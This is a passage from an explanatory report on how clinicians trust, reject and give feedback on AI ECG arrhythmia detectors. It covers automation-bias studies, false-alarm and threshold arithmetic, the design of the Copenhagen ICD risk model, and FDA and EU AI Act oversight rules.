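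Real software is wrong much less than half the time. In the Swedish primary-care study, 7% of AF labels were false. Doctors who rarely see errors may check less carefully, so the experiment could underestimate how often they accept them. The experiment also covered many kinds of ECG abnormality. Only 12 of the 100 ECGs showed AF or flutter and five showed VT or similar rhythms, too few to analyse separately.

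In the third round, the doctors chose from four proposed diagnoses and were more accurate than when they were given none. But one of the four was always correct, which real software can't guarantee, and all the doctors did this round last.

Experience seems to reduce automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These falls are larger than one would expect from the Brno results. However, reading mammograms is a different task, and the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

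A wrong computer interpretation can also affect the treatment a doctor recommends without changing how the doctor reads the ECG. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) gave residents a single ECG, with or without a wrong computer interpretation. The wrong interpretation had no effect on how residents interpreted the ECG themselves, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those who did not. The study used only one ECG and concerned poor blood supply rather than an arrhythmia, but its result is a good reason to ask doctors what they would do as well as what they see. The Norwegian study could therefore have missed some of the software's influence.

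A doctor who defers to the machine whenever she is unsure may not gain much. In *Computer-based rhythm diagnosis and its possible influence on nonexpert electrocardiogram readers* (Hakacova, Trägårdh and colleagues, 2012), two automated systems got only 28% and 25% of the cases right where non-expert clinicians had misread the rhythm. Newer detectors may well do better, but showing this requires measuring how often they are right when the clinician is wrong, not just their overall accuracy.

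### Rejecting good advice

Doctors also reject correct diagnoses. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Kutter and colleagues (2025) tested 23 physicians at a hospital in Würzburg, averaging about four years' experience. The physicians scored 56% when they read ECGs unaided and 80% when they also saw a written diagnosis. The written diagnosis was always correct, so anyone who copied it would have scored 100%. The physicians had been told that the diagnoses came from a "very good but not perfect algorithm", so they had reason to check. Partly correct answers earned half a mark, so some of the 20-point shortfall may reflect incomplete answers rather than rejected advice.

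The timing of the output also matters. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) reports the readers' accuracy in the Siena experiment on written explanations, where the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. One group gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's diagnosis from the start.

| | Less experienced readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
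| Without AI | 45% | 66% |
| AI's diagnosis shown after their own | 63% | 68% |
| AI's diagnosis shown from the start | 83% | 82% |

Experts who had already committed to a diagnosis gained almost nothing from the AI. The researchers suggest that people defend their first answer. If so, the doctors in Copenhagen may have been less likely to change their minds because they decided and explained their reasons before seeing the prediction.

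The bottom row needs more caution because those readers were different people, and nobody measured their accuracy without AI. They also outperformed the AI, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. But the paper reports fewer responses than full participation would have produced, and the first five ECGs all came with correct diagnoses. Readers who stopped early would therefore have seen an AI that was right more than 70% of the time.

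Experienced doctors in other parts of cardiology can be just as unlikely to change their judgments in response to AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI that used echocardiogram measurements identified every case of a severely narrowed heart valve. Cardiologists working alone had misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. With the AI's help, their reporting changed little, particularly among the most experienced, though they agreed with one another more and reported faster.

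The same group of people can be both too trusting and too sceptical of AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and physicians on ear infections. The students were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Telling them to trust the AI more would have reduced the second mistake but increased the first, so they needed to get better at recognising ear infections.

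### How often physicians overrule the software

Hospital records show how often physicians change automated readings, but not whether the changes were correct. In the largest recent study, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians in Los Angeles edited nearly a third of the conventional software's reports.

In the edited reports, the physicians added abnormal-rhythm terms 6,589 times and deleted them 4,971 times. Some of these edits must be pairs, as when a physician replaces "atrial fibrillation" with "atrial flutter", but the additions outnumber the deletions, which suggests that the software missed some rhythm abnormalities and reported others that weren't there. Physicians deleted pacemaker terms at the highest rate, from 58% of the edited reports that had contained them.

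These figures exclude physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports, whom the researchers treated as outliers. Including them would have raised the overall rate. No similar count seems to have been published for a machine-learning arrhythmia detector, so nobody can yet say whether physicians overrule these detectors less often than conventional software.

The Swedish records are more informative about over-reliance because experts had established which labels were false. Physicians left at least 36 of the 89 false AF and flutter labels (40%) uncorrected. The trainees in Brno accepted 31% to 42% of wrong diagnoses of all kinds, and the Norwegian GPs accepted 18% or 78%, depending on the rhythm. Acceptance evidently varies too much for one figure to describe clinicians in general.

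An overrule rate also means little without the detector's positive predictive value. With the detector that Johnson and colleagues tested, about 18% of the AF alarms and 73% of the alarms for VT lasting at least ten seconds were false, so a perfect reader would overrule those shares. A manager who saw the second figure might conclude that cardiologists had lost trust in the software, even though they were correctly rejecting false alarms.

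### When more trust makes decisions worse

The same figures show why greater trust isn't always an improvement. Suppose a cardiologist has to decide whether each alarm is true. The share that she judges correctly is:

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

where q is the positive predictive value, a is the share of true alarms that she accepts, and b is the share of false alarms that she accepts. Greater trust tends to raise both a and b. Raising a helps and raising b does harm, and the balance depends on q.

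The table applies the formula to Johnson and colleagues' alarms. The "careful reader" accepts alarms at the same rates as the cardiology trainees in Brno, who read a different kind of ECG, so the results are only an illustration. The rates for the "more trusting reader" are invented.

| How the cardiologist responds | AF alarms judged correctly | VT alarms judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alarm | 82% | 27% |
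| Rejects every alarm | 18% | 73% |
| Careful reader: accepts 89.6% of true alarms and 30.7% of false ones | 86% | 75% |
| More trusting reader: accepts 98% of true alarms and 60% of false ones | 88% | 56% |

Greater trust slightly improves the clinician's decisions about AF but makes her decisions about VT much worse. Her score on a questionnaire about trust in the detector would rise without showing either effect.

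The percentages give both kinds of mistake equal weight, although they are not equally serious. Rejecting every VT alarm gives nearly the same score as careful reading, but it dismisses every true case the detector finds. The more trusting reader dismisses only 2% of the true VT alarms, compared with about 10% for the careful reader. That may well be worth the extra false alarms if accepting an alarm means phoning the patient and rereading the strip, but it is not worth them if accepting an alarm means implanting a defibrillator.

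## How does clinician feedback become a requirement for the model?

A cardiologist who has just dismissed three false VT alarms may tell the developer that the detector is too sensitive. The developer can't do much with that until someone decides how many false alarms a day are acceptable, and how many events the detector can miss to stay within that limit. Those two numbers would turn the complaint into a requirement, meaning a property the tool must have, stated so that a test can check for it.

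### What a Dutch panel ranked

The Dutch study *Barriers, facilitators and strategies for the implementation of artificial intelligence‐based electrocardiogram interpretation* (Arends, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) asked clinicians what would help or hinder the use of AI-ECG. It used a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions, each building on the last. As a concrete example, the researchers described an algorithm they were still developing for patients with chest pain, so the answers may fit heart attacks better than arrhythmias.

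In the first round, panel members suggested barriers and facilitators in their own words, and two researchers sorted the suggestions into lists. In the second, members voted on whether each item was relevant, yes or no, and an item needed at least 70% agreement to stay on the lists. In the third, members ranked the remaining items by importance.

Forty people started the study and 25 finished. The 25 included eight ambulance professionals, five cardiologists and four ECG technicians. All 25 were open to using AI-ECG, but only one had used it in practice. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be keener than their colleagues, and the 15 who dropped out may also have been less interested.

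| Barrier | Mean rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Poor model performance | 1.5 |
| No check of ECG quality | 2.6 |
| Poor fit with existing workflows | 2.9 |
| Poor presentation of the output | 3.0 |

Poor performance clearly came first. The order of the other three is uncertain because each average, based on 25 people, has a margin of error of about 0.4.

The panel also ranked 12 facilitators. Faster recognition of subtle abnormalities came first. Explainability came ninth, behind training and detailed protocols, although most members considered it relevant enough to pass the 70% vote. The researchers also held interviews and focus groups with 19 other clinicians, who were as divided about explanation as clinicians elsewhere.

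The ranking partly reflects who was on the panel. A third of the members worked on ambulances, and the panel ranked triage before the patient reaches hospital third among the facilitators. In the interviews and focus groups, participants thought that AI-ECG would add little in a cardiology department.

### From complaint to test

"Poor model performance" may be the most important barrier, but it is too vague for a developer to test. The table shows how a hospital might turn some of the Dutch clinicians' concerns into testable requirements. All the numbers in it are invented.

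| Concern | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't check ECG quality | It rejects unreadable recordings and asks for new ones | It rejects at least 190 of 200 recordings that two technicians call unreadable, and at most 6 of 200 readable ones |
| Different settings need different thresholds | Each setting has its own limits on false alarms and missed events | On recordings from each setting, the tool stays within both limits |
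| The output doesn't lead to an action | Each output names the next step in the local protocol | At least 19 of 20 clinicians who see the output choose that step |
| The tool doesn't fit existing systems | The output appears in the patient's record, beside the previous ECG | For 100 consecutive recordings, the result reaches the right record within five minutes |

The quality test needs to limit how often the tool rejects readable recordings as well as how often it misreads bad ones. Otherwise, a tool could pass by rejecting every recording. The readable recordings should also include some ventricular fibrillation (VF), because software could mistake its chaotic signal for noise.

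Clinicians in different settings need different thresholds because they make different decisions. A GP deciding whether a patient can safely stay at home needs a tool that misses very few arrhythmias. A cardiologist considering an invasive procedure needs one that is rarely wrong when it reports an arrhythmia. The Dutch participants wanted both options, and thought that cardiologists might also need more detailed output than GPs.

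Naming the next step for each output requires clinicians to agree on it, as well as a change to the software. One GP dreaded phoning a cardiologist about an AI result and being told, "The algorithm may say that, but I don't think the ECG is abnormal". Developers cannot prevent that conversation, so the GPs and the hospital have to agree beforehand which outputs justify a referral. Nurses in the study also wanted clear instructions for acting on each output.

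The last requirement would save GPs some work, since getting a cardiologist's opinion on an ECG can mean scanning it, emailing it and waiting for a reply. It would also avoid the main nuisance of the EAGLE trial, where alerts arrived by email rather than in the patient's record.

### Ten false alarms a day

Suppose a clinic receives 400 ICD transmissions a day, 12 of which contain a true event, and its staff have time for at most 10 false alarms. All the false alarms must come from the 388 transmissions without an event, so:

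minimum specificity = 1 − (10 ÷ 388) = 97.4%

A developer could meet this requirement by raising the threshold (the risk score above which the software sounds an alarm) instead of improving the model. The table gives invented results for one model at four thresholds.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms a day | Specificity | Events found | Events missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
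| 20% | 39 | 89.9% | 11 | 1 | 22% |
| 40% | 19 | 95.1% | 10 | 2 | 34% |
| 60% | 10 | 97.4% | 9 | 3 | 47% |
| 80% | 4 | 99.0% | 6 | 6 | 60% |

A threshold of 60% meets the limit but misses three events a day, or about 1,100 a year. At 80%, staff would probably be happier with the detector because most of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss half of the events.

The clinic therefore needs a second limit, such as one missed event a day. No threshold in the table satisfies both limits. The clinic could relax the limit on missed events or find more staff time. If each false alarm takes ten minutes, lowering the threshold from 60% to 20% would add nearly five hours of work a day and find two more events. If neither option is acceptable, the clinic needs a better model, and the developer can use the two limits to work out how much better it has to be.

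"At most 10 a day" is also stricter than an average of 10 a day. With a specificity of 97.4%, the clinic would average 10 false alarms a day, and if these occurred independently, it would get more than 10 on about four days in ten. To stay within the limit on 95% of days, it would need to average about six, which requires a specificity of 98.4%.

The test has to be large enough to show that the detector meets the limit. Two false alarms in 100 event-free transmissions would give a specificity of 98%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 93% to 99%. Eighty false alarms in 4,000 would give the same specificity with an interval of 97.5% to 98.4%. That would show that the detector meets the 97.4% requirement, but not the stricter one. The clinic would receive 4,000 event-free transmissions in less than two weeks.

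### Building the Copenhagen model

The developers of the Copenhagen tool, which estimates an ICD patient's risk of VT or VF in the next 30 days, consulted clinicians before they had a model. According to Matthiesen, they first observed the remote monitoring clinic. They then held eight design workshops, three with an electrophysiologist and five with a consultant cardiologist, to sketch the interface and choose the model's inputs.

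The raw data described 74,149 arrhythmia episodes in 1,251 patients, with seven facts about each episode, such as its type, its duration and how the ICD treated it. Two data scientists and the cardiologist turned these into 48 features, the model's inputs. They grouped episodes by day and summarised the patient's recent history, so a feature might be the number of VT episodes in the past week.

The developers compared several kinds of model and chose a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A neural network designed for data that change over time performed worse and was harder to explain. The closest competitor, another tree-based method called gradient boosting, detected more of the true events, but a larger share of the random forest's alarms were correct.

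The electrophysiologists who later tried the tool would probably have approved, since one wanted an alarm "only" when something really was wrong. Their team had already abandoned OptiVol, an alarm for fluid build-up in heart failure, because its false alarms created too much work.

But the tool seems to have missed many events. In testing, 96% of its outputs were correct, as were 67% of its alarms and 97% of its all-clear results. If all three figures refer to the same threshold, they imply about 33 alarms in every 1,000 transmissions, 22 of them correct, and about 29 missed events among the other 967. The tool would have caught only 22 of 51 events, or 43%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be as high as 66%, but even then about a third of the events would have raised no alarm. The all-clear results were usually right mainly because VT and VF were rare.

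Some of the electrophysiologists thought clinics might want to adjust the threshold, which the developers had set at 28%, to suit local workflows. Raising it to reduce false alarms could cause clinics to miss events. In one of the simulation's cases, the tool estimated a 40-year-old woman's risk at 35.4%, and she had VT or VF within 30 days. A clinic using a 40% threshold would have received no alarm about her. Any tool with an adjustable threshold should therefore show staff how many events they can expect to miss at each setting.

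Trying the tool on real cases also produced requirements that are much easier to meet. One doctor objected to a risk of "58.6%" because the decimal implied a precision that the evidence might not support. The developers could show whole numbers or broad risk bands instead. The tool could also warn users when the ICD's settings have recently changed, since one such change had given it misleading data.

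### When clinicians ask for the wrong thing

Clinicians who have never used a tool have to guess what will matter. Nearly all of the Dutch panel were in this position, and the algorithm they were asked to imagine was not yet finished. The Copenhagen team learned about OptiVol's false alarms only by using it. One of them said of new algorithms, "you only really discover that when you work with it". Developers should treat early requests as provisional and ask again after a few weeks of use.

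Clinicians' requests can also conflict. If a cardiologist wants every measurement and a GP wants one clear instruction, a single screen won't suit both. The design may then default to the preferences of whoever attends the workshops. Two doctors attended the Copenhagen workshops, although the electrophysiologists later expected technicians and nurses to use the tool to sort transmissions. The Dutch researchers struggled to recruit ambulance staff, the largest group on their panel, for interviews, so they know how this group ranked the items but less about why.

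Even a feature that everyone wants may not improve care. Explanations, for instance, tend to raise clinicians' confidence more than their accuracy. A feature that doesn't improve decisions might still be worth keeping for convenience, but it shouldn't count as a safety measure.

### Feedback that changed the display

In recent examples, clinicians' feedback mostly concerns what a tool shows. In a 2025 study, *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, five cardiologists in Kyoto assessed ways to explain an AI's output about patients who had undergone a catheter procedure for AF. They favoured four, including highlighting the features that contributed to the output and comparing the patient with others. They rejected explanations that showed only part of a graph. The developers built a web prototype around these preferences without changing the detector,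 and three cardiologists then evaluated the prototype.

Developers in other parts of cardiac care work similarly. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, a 2026 study, concerns the specialists who run the heart–lung machine during surgery. The researchers turned interviews into design requirements, drew simple screens, and revised them after more feedback. The specialists wanted to see how the AI reached its recommendations, but did not want the software to force them to respond when they were busy.

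To change the model itself, developers need information about its individual mistakes. *Failures Reveal What Metrics Miss* (2026) argues that an overall accuracy score can show whether a new version of an ECG model is better, but little about why the old one failed on a particular recording. The researchers therefore built an AI agent that examines failed cases, proposes changes to the model and tests them. The agent automates some of the work human experts usually do, but it relies on recordings and measurements rather than clinicians' complaints.

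Clinicians could supply such cases during ordinary work. The arrhythmia system in *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) lets them confirm, modify or reject each finding before finalising a report, and it stores the reports for audit. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Disease Diagnosis* (November 2025) recommends that clinicians flag false predictions and add clinical context to help developers retrain their models. However, there seems to be no published example from 2025 or 2026 of clinicians' corrections demonstrably improving an arrhythmia detector already in use.

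Retraining on corrections also has two risks. The first is that clinicians may confirm a mistake, as 31 of 40 Norwegian GPs did when software reported VT in a normal recording. Retraining on those answers would reinforce the error. The second is that clinicians mostly correct the findings they see, so a developer would hear a lot about false alarms and very little about missed arrhythmias. Retraining on that feedback could have the same effect as raising the threshold. To prevent both problems, experts would need to check the corrections and read a random sample of recordings that raised no alarm.

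Some developers are trying to meet the demand for advice on what to do next. *Cardiologent* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that detects arrhythmias across a patient's whole record, judges how urgent they are and recommends treatment, citing a guideline for each conclusion. Cardiologists scored it above the other systems on every task. This is close to what the Dutch nurses and GPs wanted, although high scores from cardiologists don't show that a nurse would act on the advice correctly.

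### What electrophysiologists ask researchers to report

The 2025 statement by Svennberg and colleagues, written for European and American heart rhythm societies, includes a checklist of 29 items that AI studies in electrophysiology should report. The writing group started with 33 candidate items and chose the final list through its own Delphi process, with a 75% threshold. It then applied the checklist to studies published between May 2021 and May 2024.

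Several items match what the Dutch panel wanted to know. The table shows how often studies reported them.

| Checklist item | 31 studies of AF | 18 studies of sudden cardiac death |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and place in the clinical workflow | 100% | 44% |
| Handling of poor-quality or missing data | 65% | 50% |
| Results on data from a different source | 58% | 28% |
| Analysis of the model's errors | 55% | 50% |

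About a third of the AF studies did not explain how they dealt with poor-quality recordings, although the lack of a quality check came second among the Dutch panel's barriers. Without that information, a hospital can't tell whether a detector will remain accurate on the hospital's own noisy recordings.

The checklist covers how a study is reported, so a study of a poor detector could still satisfy every item. It also has no item on testing the tool with users or on how clinicians should oversee it.

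### What US and EU rules demand

Regulators pay more attention to users. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published final guidance on human factors, or how a device's design affects whether people use it safely (FDA, 2026). In human factors testing, intended users carry out realistic tasks while researchers look for dangerous mistakes. The guidance applies generally to all devices the agency's device centre reviews, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS.

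Not every manufacturer has to submit test results. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on the interface's history of use, its complexity and how well existing safeguards control the risks. The maker of a detector with a familiar display might therefore submit no new user tests, though the FDA recommends that manufacturers keep the information.

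In January 2025, FDA issued a separate draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with appendices on transparency and usability. Henry and Forton (2026) describe its advice on interface design and user testing as fairly extensive. Like the final guidance, it doesn't bind manufacturers.

A US federal regulation, *21 C.F.R. § 870.2345*, requires manufacturers of ECG software sold directly to the public, such as a smartwatch app, to show that users can operate the device from its labelling alone and interpret the output correctly. The law is therefore more explicit about testing with the watch's owner than with the cardiologist who later receives the recording.

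US rules also affect how quickly a manufacturer can respond to feedback. Yoo (2025) describes FDA guidance, finalised in August 2025, on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies how it intends to modify an AI device and how it will test each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A developer who expects clinicians to ask for different thresholds could include those changes in the original plan.

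The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including medical AI that needs an outside body's assessment under the device rules. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring have an earlier date, 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

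A detector already on the market by August 2028 will generally fall under these duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. For other systems, the exemption could discourage manufacturers from redesigning an old detector in response to clinicians' complaints, because doing so might bring it under the new duties. The existing medical device rules apply throughout.

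The 2026 regulation also softened a duty that affects hospitals. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. A hospital could probably comply by offering a course, without showing that its cardiologists know how often the detector's VT alarms are wrong.

The European rules may change again. The European Commission has proposed moving the AI requirements for medical devices into the device rules, a regulatory specialist told RAPS. MedTech Europe, a trade association whose members would prefer a single set of rules, calls that revision "the critical vehicle" for its remaining concerns. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying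 the device rules.
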